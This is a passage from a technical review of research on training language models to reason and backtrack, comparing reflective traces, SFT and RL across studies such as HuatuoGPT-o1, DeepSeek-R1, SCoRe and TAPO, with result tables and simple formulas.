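Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was after SFT, KL measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ is 0.03. If the drift over a response amounts to 10, a correct answer earns 0.7 instead of 1. At 30 it earns 0.1, no more than a wrong answer from a model that has not drifted. The penalty stops the model from chasing rewards with text very unlike what it learned in SFT. (One equation in the 2024 paper has a plus sign here, which would pay the model for drifting. The pseudocode has the minus sign.)

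RL raised the average by 1.1 points for the model trained on final responses, 2.6 for the one trained on simple reasoning and 3.6 for the one trained on reflective traces. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the model more ways to find a high-scoring answer. But adding simple reasoning increased the gain from RL more (1.5 points) than moving from simple to reflective traces did (1.0 point), and here too the more reflective traces are longer. After both stages, the reflective model was 3 points ahead of the simple one, similar to ASTRO's lead of 2 to 4 points over its direct-solution model in mathematics.

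RL also helped the other versions, adding 2.4 points to the 70B model's average. For a Chinese version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT added about 2 points on four Chinese medical tests, and RL added another 2.7.

The choice of algorithm mattered nearly as much as the choice of traces. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised the reflective model's average by only 1.2 points. RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same question and needs no value model, raised it by 2.7. Chen and colleagues think DPO did worse because the responses it trains on do not come from the model as it changes during training.

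### What became of HuatuoGPT-o1

These scores are out of date because HuatuoGPT-o1 appeared in December 2024, a month before R1, and newer models have since replaced both its teacher and the Llama models it started from. The comparisons between its training methods are still informative, and other researchers continue to use its data.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025), for example, starts from a 7B version of the model and reuses both the 20,000 RL problems and the released verifier. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) uses the SFT and RL sets together as one of several medical training sets. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a version of the data that has Chen and colleagues' problems but traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4o. This version doesn't need the search because R1 reflects without being told that its answer is wrong.

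*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) re-evaluated the models in 12 languages. On MedExpQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the 8B model scored 60.0% in English and 67.2% in Spanish, but only 4.8% in Zulu. Random guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The 70B model scored 79.2% in English, 81.6% in Spanish and 51.2% in Zulu.

### Why the same RL worked on Qwen but not on Llama

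Chen and colleagues showed that reflective traces and RL work well together, but not why. In March 2025, Gandhi and colleagues studied this more directly by giving Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical RL training on Countdown, using PPO for 250 steps with four attempts at each puzzle. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to rise. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

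A comparison of the models' responses used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours: backtracking, checking results, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked, so greater size did not fully close the gap with Qwen.

Gandhi and colleagues then taught Llama the missing behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles, telling it which behaviours to use and which to avoid. One set of traces contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four. For each set, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 traces and then repeated the RL.

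Llama improved substantially with each set, and the set with all four behaviours brought it level with Qwen. Empty reasoning helped Llama no more than the placeholder text described earlier, and it harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

Another training set contained only traces that had the right behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama trained on these traces did as well after RL as Llama trained on correct ones. This makes sense if the traces mainly give the model things to try, since it can then learn from the RL reward which attempts succeed.

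When Llama had learned all four behaviours from the traces, RL increased backtracking and checking but reduced subgoal-setting and working backwards. When it had learned backtracking and either subgoal-setting or working backwards, but not both, the second behaviour survived RL. Qwen eventually stopped writing out its checks, such as noting that 8 × 35 = 280 was too high, and simply tried one combination after another. Counting written checks would therefore miss some of the searching that a trained model does.

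### Why the starting frequency matters

A simplified model shows how strongly RL depends on what a model does at the start. Suppose a model backtracks in a share $p$ of its attempts. It succeeds with probability $s_1$ when it backtracks and $s_0$ when it doesn't, so its expected reward is

$$J = p\, s_1 + (1-p)\, s_0$$

If a single parameter $\theta$ controls $p$ through the usual logistic function, the push that training gives to $\theta$ is

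$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

If backtracking raises the success rate by 30 percentage points and the model backtracks in 20% of its attempts, reinforcement learning's push towards backtracking is 0.048. If the model backtracks in only 0.1% of its attempts, the push is about 0.0003, or 160 times weaker. In this mathematical model, a behaviour that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common.

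The last factor, $s_1 - s_0$, is zero or negative if backtracking does not help, and RL then leaves backtracking unchanged or removes it. Good traces therefore have to make a behaviour both common enough and useful enough for RL to reinforce. SFT on 1,000 traces evidently did both for Llama on Countdown.

Countdown is a favourable case because solving it is mostly search, and Claude's traces were solutions to the same kind of puzzle. The mathematical text described earlier had the same effect without any Countdown examples, so the result does not depend entirely on practice with the game. However, the evidence still comes from one game, models with three billion parameters and a short RL run.

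Evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7 points higher on average when SFT on long traces preceded RL than when RL started from the base model. RL added only 2.6 points to the model after SFT, so most of the lead existed before RL began. The two models were also tested with different sampling settings, so the 8.7-point difference is approximate.

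RL sometimes fails altogether without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason over several rounds in a fixed structure, and RL collapsed without the SFT stage. A model that has never seen the structure would rarely produce it by chance.

Researchers were still building these "cold starts" in mid-2026. For open-ended tasks, *OPERA* (2026) interrupts a model whenever it writes a cue such as "wait", has it revisit its reasoning, and selects coherent continuations as training data. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) prepares Qwen3-8B for RL with 45,000 examples, including corrections of the model's own wrong answers. Without this preparation, the model's corrections contain a lot of text that it assigns very low probability, and the RL method then has to suppress much of what the model could learn from them.

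### Coherent reasoning matters more than correct answers

Gandhi and colleagues' result with wrong answers has a parallel in SFT without RL. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then damaged the traces in various ways and repeated the training. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks:

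| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| All reflective keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

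(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with 70% of their digits replaced still produced nearly two thirds of the gain, even though many of those traces must have contained false statements such as 1 + 1 = 3. The model could presumably already do arithmetic and was learning how to organise a long solution. But the gain disappeared when inserted steps meant that the steps no longer followed from one another, even though every inserted step came from a correct trace. Shuffling the steps had a similar effect.

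Reflective wording alone did not improve accuracy. A model trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted used words like "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but it was no more accurate. Removing all of these words from otherwise intact traces lowered the trained model's accuracy by only about 3 points.

Li and colleagues deleted all the reasoning steps from QwQ's traces, leaving only its correct, step-by-step final solutions. Training on these solutions made the model worse than it was before. The comparison is useful because the teacher and problems were the same as for the full traces, but it does not settle whether reflection caused the difference, because the solutions were also far shorter. ASTRO's direct solutions helped a Llama model, so training on direct solutions is not always harmful.

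Li and colleagues conclude that structure, including reflection and backtracking, matters more than content. Their experiments are clear evidence that structure matters, but weaker evidence about reflection in particular, because a linear proof would also stop making sense if someone replaced its steps with steps from other proofs.

The gains from intact traces can be large. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 17,000 traces from R1 raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. The model may already have had much of this ability. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fine-tuning helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and using a perfect verifier to pick the best. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of those problems even with eight attempts at each, and gained very little from the traces.

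The training also had drawbacks. On AIME, the model trained on QwQ's traces wrote almost 16,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 800 for the original model. Training on R1's traces lowered accuracy on multilingual grade-school maths from 42.3% to 33.7%.

### Can RL find backtracking by itself?

R1-Zero is the best-known model that improved through RL without any prepared traces. To track its reflection, DeepSeek-AI counted how often it used ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

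DeepSeek-AI describes this as the model developing reflection on its own. But a higher limit on response length may partly explain the timing of the last change. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, which gave the model room to reconsider its reasoning more often, and both response length and accuracy jumped.

Reflection was also present before RL. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-AI reports that the base model's training text included many answers generated by OpenAI's models and a significant amount of reasoning.

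The evidence suggests that RL usually amplifies reflection rather than creating it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different stages of pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait". Models could recover from such reasoning before any RL. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the use of "wait" to pretraining and to mid-training, a later phase that often uses more carefully selected text. The model in *SRPO* (2025) did little checking early in RL and much more later, as one would expect of a rare behaviour that earns rewards.

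DeepSeek-AI tried to rule out the influence of earlier reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently produce large gains without o1-style traces in the pretraining data. But older mathematical text also contains some checks and backtracks, and a rise in accuracy alone does not show that the model learned to backtrack.

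Scale may explain some of the contrast between R1-Zero and Llama. R1-Zero generated 512 responses in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million. Gandhi and colleagues' runs produced about 256,000, from a model less than a hundredth of the size. Llama did not start backtracking in 250 steps, but it might have with more training. However, in DeepSeek-AI's own early attempts with a 7B and a 16B model, responses became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

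Even where RL works alone, prepared traces can have other benefits. R1, which had a cold start, reached 79.8% on AIME 2024, hardly more than R1-Zero's 77.9%, and did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). But it was much better at following instructions, scoring 83.3% against 46.6% on a standard test. The cold start alone accounted for more than half of that gain. For a model this large, the traces seem to have helped more with producing usable answers than with mathematical ability.

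Training on the traces made smaller models much more accurate. DeepSeek-AI gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of RL, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after SFT on R1's traces, without RL. This approach still depends on RL, because the traces owed their quality to RL on a much larger model. The result therefore supports running RL on a large model and training smaller models on its traces.

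Researchers have also applied RL without reasoning traces to medicine. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) describes AlphaMed, which starts from the same two Llama models as HuatuoGPT-o1 and trains with a rule-based reward.

### A proof that depends on what the examples leave out

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach efficient backtracking where one kind of SFT cannot. They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph. The walk starts at a fork with $W$ branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch contains $K$ pairs of nodes in a row, with $L$ parallel edges joining the nodes in each pair.

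Their very simple language model chooses the next edge using only the current edge and its direction, without information about the target or the branches it has already tried. It therefore has to enter branches at random and walk back out of the wrong ones. After pretraining, it picks an edge at random at each node, so it can already turn back but does so inefficiently.

The SFT examples are shortest paths to the target, with no dead ends and no returns. They teach the model to keep going forward, but its choices on the way back never appear in the data and so stay random. At the first node of each pair it reaches on the way back, $L$ of the $L+1$ edges lead further back. At the second, only one does. The model therefore makes both choices correctly with probability

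$$\frac{L}{L+1} \times \frac{1}{L+1} = \frac{L}{(L+1)^2}$$

After a wrong choice, it turns round and walks all the way to the dead end again, because that is what SFT taught it. Each extra pair thus multiplies the expected time to get out by about $(L+1)^2/L$. With $L = 5$, the factor is 7.2, and for a branch with 15 pairs it comes to about 7 trillion. (Wei and Kim's theorem gives the growth as $L^K$, but the recurrence in their proof implies this faster rate.)

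RL gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step, so wandering in a wrong branch lowers the reward. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep moving in its current direction, whether forward or back. Its expected time then grows only in proportion to $WK$. In their simulation with 15 branches, 15 pairs per branch and $L = 5$, the model needed about 900 steps.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the SFT examples contain no backtracking. HuatuoGPT-o1's traces and most of the others described so far contain a lot of backtracking, so the theorem does not apply to them. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RL model's own traces removes SFT's disadvantage, and the expected time again grows in proportion to $WK$. The difference between the two methods in the proof therefore depends on whether the model trains on returns from dead ends, which can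 come from its own attempts or from written examples.

The other assumptions make backtracking easier to learn than it is in practice. The verifier ends the walk as soon as it reaches the target, so the model never has to judge whether it has found the answer. Dead ends are also obvious because the only edge leads back, while a wrong diagnosis or a flawed proof has no such sign.

The theoretical model has a much worse memory than a real language model, which can read its earlier attempts. Wei and Kim show how much this matters by adding a program that stops the model from taking the same edge twice in the same direction. The SFT model's expected time then falls from exponential to proportional to $WKL$, only $L$ times that of the RL model.

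The pretrained model in this proof already backtracks at random, so RL does not introduce the behavior. When $L = 5$, the pretrained model makes the harder of the two choices correctly one time in six. It resembles Qwen, which already backtracked before RL, more than Llama, which hardly did.

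## Do models trained this way correct their own mistakes?

Models trained on reflective traces usually correct only a few of their wrong answers. The training mostly improves the first answer they reach.

Suppose a model's first candidate answer, the first complete answer in its trace, is right with probability $a$. When that answer is wrong, later reflection repairs it with probability $c$. When it is right, reflection spoils it with probability $d$. Reflection then changes accuracy by

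$$(1-a)c - ad$$

With $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.05$ and $d = 0.01$, repairs add 1 percentage point and spoiled answers take away 0.8, which leaves a gain of 0.2 points.

Reflection helps only if $c/d$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 4 times the spoiling rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. At the rates Ma and colleagues measured for their S2R-trained Qwen model, reflection helps only if first-answer accuracy is below 76% for the model after SFT, or below 93% after RL.

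### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reflection adds in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason through RL and others through distillation. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to questions from five maths benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that contained a complete answer, and a rule-based verifier checked those answers. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marked answers in a sample of 100 responses. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

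More than 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure alone does not show that the models are bad at repair, because reflection can repair only wrong answers. But there were many wrong answers to repair, since more than half of the responses were to AIME questions, where models' accuracy ranges from about 30% to 80%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although reflecting more on the hard ones would help most.

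Kang and colleagues used these findings to save computation. They trained a small model to detect complete answers and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This cut the number of tokens by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model to predict from the question whether reflection is likely to correct a mistake. If so, Qwen continues to its third answer. With both models, Qwen used 24.5% fewer tokens, with an average accuracy of 81.8%. Other settings ranged from 12% fewer tokens with a loss of about 1 point in accuracy to 40.7% fewer tokens with a loss of 8.1 points.

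Stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which raised the error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%. The text after the first answer had therefore reduced errors by about a fifth. On AIME 2025, stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Some of the loss may come from the detector, which can mistake an intermediate result for an answer.

### More reflection in the training data

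Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflection. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets from them. They cut the traces after the first candidate answer for the first set, after the second for the second set, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote each trace then added the final response. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 questions and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

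They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these sets. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on traces cut at the sixth answer gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces cut at the first, even though the sixth-answer set covered half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3. The models used about as many tokens as before to reach a first answer, then wrote an extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per response.

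These traces repeatedly reach the same correct answer, so they are mostly examples of confirmation. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to study repair. For about 6,000 problems, they collected one trace in which a right answer follows a wrong one and another in which every candidate answer is right. They then trained models, varying the share of problems that used the corrective trace. The repair rate in the table is the probability that the next candidate answer is right when the current one is wrong.

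| Corrective traces | Llama repair rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen repair rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither the repair rate nor the accuracy shows any trend. Models trained on thousands of repairs were no better at repairing mistakes than models trained on none.

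Kang and colleagues' result suggests that corrective traces may not teach models to correct their mistakes. This casts some doubt on Chen and colleagues' extension procedure, which mainly adds such traces to the data. HuatuoGPT-o1's gains could still be real and come from better first diagnoses. Its test scores cover only final answers, so they can't show whether the gains come from better first diagnoses or from correction.

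The two cases differ because, in Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B found its own mistakes, while GPT-4o was given a verdict. If anything, this should make the Qwen corrections easier to learn, since something in the text is more likely to have prompted them. The experiment covers only mathematics and SFT. Even the set without corrective traces came from a model that reflects a lot, so the table doesn't compare reflective traces with direct solutions.

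RL had a similar effect in the two pairs of models that Kang and colleagues compared. In a 7B model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32B model, it raised them by 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues do not count backtracks that a model makes before it has a complete answer. In the earlier example of the hall with closed rows, they would count the change of answer from 395 to 385, but not the percentage calculation abandoned before it. On harder problems the first answer comes later in the response, so a "first try" may follow several abandoned approaches. Their finding therefore applies to rechecking a finished answer, and is little evidence about the partial backtracks in methods such as Stream of Search. It does cover HuatuoGPT-o1's rejected attempts, because each ends in a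 complete diagnosis.

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for corrections at any point in a trace on physics problems. They searched for 13 patterns of wording, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake". They started with a 7B Qwen model distilled from R1, which already backtracked often. They trained one copy on correct traces collected from Qwen3-30B-A3B by rejection sampling, and another with RL. The table shows results on the easier of their synthetic problems.

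| Model | Accuracy | Backtracks per trace | In correct traces | In wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After SFT | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| After RL | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |

SFT raised accuracy by 19 points and cut the number of backtracks by 40%. Having fewer mistakes to correct can't fully explain the drop, because backtracks also became rarer in traces that ended in a wrong answer. Here too, the model seems to have improved mainly at getting things right without correction.

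RL left the total number of backtracks almost unchanged, but backtracks became more common in correct traces. This is partly because the RL model solves harder problems, which take more backtracking, but that is unlikely to be the only reason. If nothing else had changed, the newly correct traces would have to average about 41 backtracks, well above the average of 31.4 in the original model's failures. RL therefore probably made some of the backtracking more productive.

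RL also helped more than SFT on unfamiliar problems from textbooks and lecture notes, raising accuracy from 8.8% to 14.4%, while SFT raised it only to 10.1%. Woodward and colleagues suggest that SFT overrides more of the model's existing self-correction than RL does.

### Why reflection might improve first answers

Reflections that correct no mistakes can still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, and that this variety helps the model solve new problems.

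Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, provide some support for this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from R1 and estimated how much each trace contributed. The estimate approximates what would happen if a trace $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability the model assigns to a set of correct answers, $L(z)$ is the training loss on the trace, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If $I(z)$ is positive, giving the trace more weight should make correct answers more likely. To estimate a single passage's contribution, Kou and colleagues calculated the score with and without it.

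Passages containing a search for another approach after a correct answer had a positive influence on both mathematics and programming, larger than that of passages containing checks for errors. Kou and colleagues then used GPT-4o to remove these explorations from the training data and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The removal also left less training text, which might explain the drop. Kang and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own experiment by keeping the number of tokens equal.

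Learning to check may also help a model to reason. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained very small models (1 million to 16 million parameters) to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Some of the models also learned to label their own steps as right or wrong. On multiplication, this extra training made the 1-million and 4-million-parameter models much more accurate, even in tests where they did not use the labels. Yu and colleagues think learning to judge steps improves the model's internal representation of the problem. But simple right-or-wrong labels did not help the largest model.

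### Whose mistakes does the model learn to correct?

One likely reason for the low repair rates is that reflective traces often correct someone else's mistakes. SFT on a teacher's trace raises the probability

$$\pi_\theta(\text{repair} \mid x, \text{teacher's mistake})$$

but on a new question the model needs a high value of

$$\pi_\theta(\text{repair} \mid x, \text{its own mistake})$$

GPT-4o attributed the cardiac patient's condition to alcohol, and the trace shows how to question that diagnosis. A small LLaMA model might instead overlook the absence of P waves or fail to interpret it, and the trace does not show how to recover from either error.

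Kumar and colleagues (2024) described this mismatch in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model answers a question, reads its own answer and writes a second one. RL trains the model on these attempts, so the mistakes are always its own. They compared SCoRe with Pair-SFT, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of wrong and right attempts.

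A model can evidently learn to repair the mistakes it is shown without learning to repair its own. Pair-SFT did nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs supplied by the test, a task on which SCoRe raised accuracy from 47.3% to 60.6%. But when the models had to revise their own programs, Pair-SFT did worse than no training, while SCoRe's second attempts were 12.2 points better than its first.

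On mathematics problems, SCoRe's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. It repaired 14.5% of wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model, and changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the benefit came from a lower $d$ in the formula, because the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. A model can also become too cautious. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) explains that Kumar and colleagues' second concern was that a model may learn to make only minimal edits instead of real repairs.

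A month earlier, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye et al., 2024) had reported better results with artificial mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic grade-school maths problems and inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each immediately retracted. Models trained on this "retry" data became more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free data, and they did not pick up a habit of making mistakes. Even at the highest retry rate in the comparison, 0.5, their solutions contained on average 0.05 or fewer unnecessary quantities in most tests. Leaving the mistakes out of the loss made little difference. A program can cover most of the possible mistakes in such narrow problems, so the mismatch should be smaller than in medicine or competition mathematics.

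### Training on the model's own mistakes

One remedy is to collect mistakes from the model being trained. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) does this for models working on multi-turn tasks. It returns the task to its state just before the model's first mistake, adds a hint about how to recover, and has the model continue. It then deletes the hint from the saved example. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) guides the model token by token on its own incorrect reasoning. It argues that the reflection models write does not reliably correct errors.

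*Learning from Your Own Mistakes* describes a method called TAPO that builds corrections during RL:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. If at least two are right and at least four are wrong, the program pairs up to four wrong solutions with right ones.
3. For each pair, the model copies the wrong solution up to and including its first mistake, adds a phrase that signals a change of mind, and continues correctly to the end.
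4. The verifier checks the new trace, and RL makes successful corrections more likely and failed ones less likely.

The experiments started from the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model described earlier and compared TAPO with ordinary RL over the same number of training steps. To see where the gains came from, the researchers had a larger Qwen model classify the responses. "Direct" is the share of correct answers that involved no reflection. "Effective" is the share of attempted corrections that found the error, explained it accurately and reached the right answer.

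| Test | Accuracy, RL | Accuracy, TAPO | Direct, RL | Direct, TAPO | Effective, RL | Effective, TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.9% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 47.5% | 52.0% | 63.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 22.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 28.8% | 31.5% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 33.8% | 36.8% |

TAPO improved both measures on all three tests, which is some of the best evidence that training on corrections can improve repair. But the direct share can also rise because a model reflects less often, and the effective share can rise because it attempts only the easier corrections. Both measures also cover only questions that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

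The gains depended on RL. SFT on the same kind of traces slightly lowered accuracy on all three tests, for example from 31.7% to 30.6% on AIME 2024. After the same 200 steps, TAPO reached 46.7% and ordinary RL reached 41.5%. Unlike RL, SFT gives the model no feedback about which corrections fail.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports a similar result for two Qwen3 models. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each of the model's wrong solutions and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the model, which could also see a worked solution, then wrote the correction. Fine-tuning on these corrections made the models better at predicting the text of new corrections. But when the models had to continue from a mistake without help, they did worse than models trained with a standard method that used no written corrections. Training on corrections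 alone also lowered average accuracy on five maths tests, by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 points for the 8B model.

This small pilot had only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and both models could already solve 86% to 92% of them. It still suggests that using the model's own mistakes is not enough. The copy that wrote the corrections was given the solution and instructions for the repair, so it didn't have to detect that anything was wrong.

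### How well does a model have to check its work?

Models can sometimes recover from a mistake without finding it. Qiu and Agarwal gave three Qwen3 models the beginning of a solution that contained an error. The models repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution in 48.5% to 66.0% of attempts without help, and in 74.5% to 88.5% when they were also given a worked solution. In a separate test, the models had to judge whether the beginning of a solution was correct so far, and even with the worked solution they identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. Responses in the wrong format counted as failures, which lowers these figures somewhat. The models probably often recovered by solving the problem again, without working out what had gone wrong.

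Yu and colleagues prove that even weak checking can help if the model can retry freely. Suppose each step is right with probability $\mu$, and the model then checks it. It wrongly rejects a right step with probability $e_-$ and wrongly accepts a wrong one with probability $e_+$. Whenever it rejects a step, it tries again from the same position. The probability that an accepted step is right is

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

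This is higher than $\mu$ whenever $e_- + e_+ < 1$, which means the check is better than random guessing. Suppose 90% of steps are right, and the check rejects 10% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones. An accepted step is then right about 94% of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 35% to 55%, and the model needs fewer than 12 attempts in total on average.

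In Yu and colleagues' experiments, checking generally helped as long as the models did not reject too many correct steps. RL then made them reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, without making the checks more accurate overall. This shift makes sense if training limits the number of attempts, because a wrongly rejected step uses one up.

The proof assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Real models often repeat themselves, as GPT-4o did with the cardiac patient. Yu and colleagues note that if a rejection suggests that the step is hard for the model, the check has to be more accurate than the theorem requires.

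Repetition seems common on open-ended tasks. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions for a psychological test or find existing ones that were not already in it. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models then learned which of their questions had failed, wrote about why, and tried again.

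The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after a second attempt, but a second attempt with the same 23% chance of success would have raised it to about 41%. When the second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% that Weatherhead and colleagues would expect by chance. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection they tried.

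The experiment tested prompting rather than training, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The graders were also language models, and they agreed only moderately with human graders. But the comparison with a simple retry is useful for trained models too, because a right answer after a written reflection may be due more to the second attempt than to the reflection.

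## How much backtracking should the training data contain?

The best amount depends on the task. In controlled experiments on puzzles, it ranged from no backtracks to five or more per trace, and too many backtracks could be worse than none.

### Setting the number of backtracks

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) varied the number of backtracks in the training data for three kinds of puzzle: Countdown with four to six numbers, Sudoku with 30 to 60 empty cells, and one-dimensional ARC. In one-dimensional ARC, the model sees a few rows of coloured cells before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new row.

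For Countdown and Sudoku, Cai and colleagues used a search program to build a tree of possible moves. To make a trace with $k$ backtracks, they wrote out the correct path and added $k$ detours. Each detour enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. In the ARC traces, a detour consists of trying a wrong rule, finding that it doesn't reproduce the examples, and trying another.

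They fine-tuned three models on each set of traces and then trained them with RL, using a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table shows accuracy after both stages.

| Puzzle | Backtracks per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| ARC | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| ARC | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
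| ARC | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
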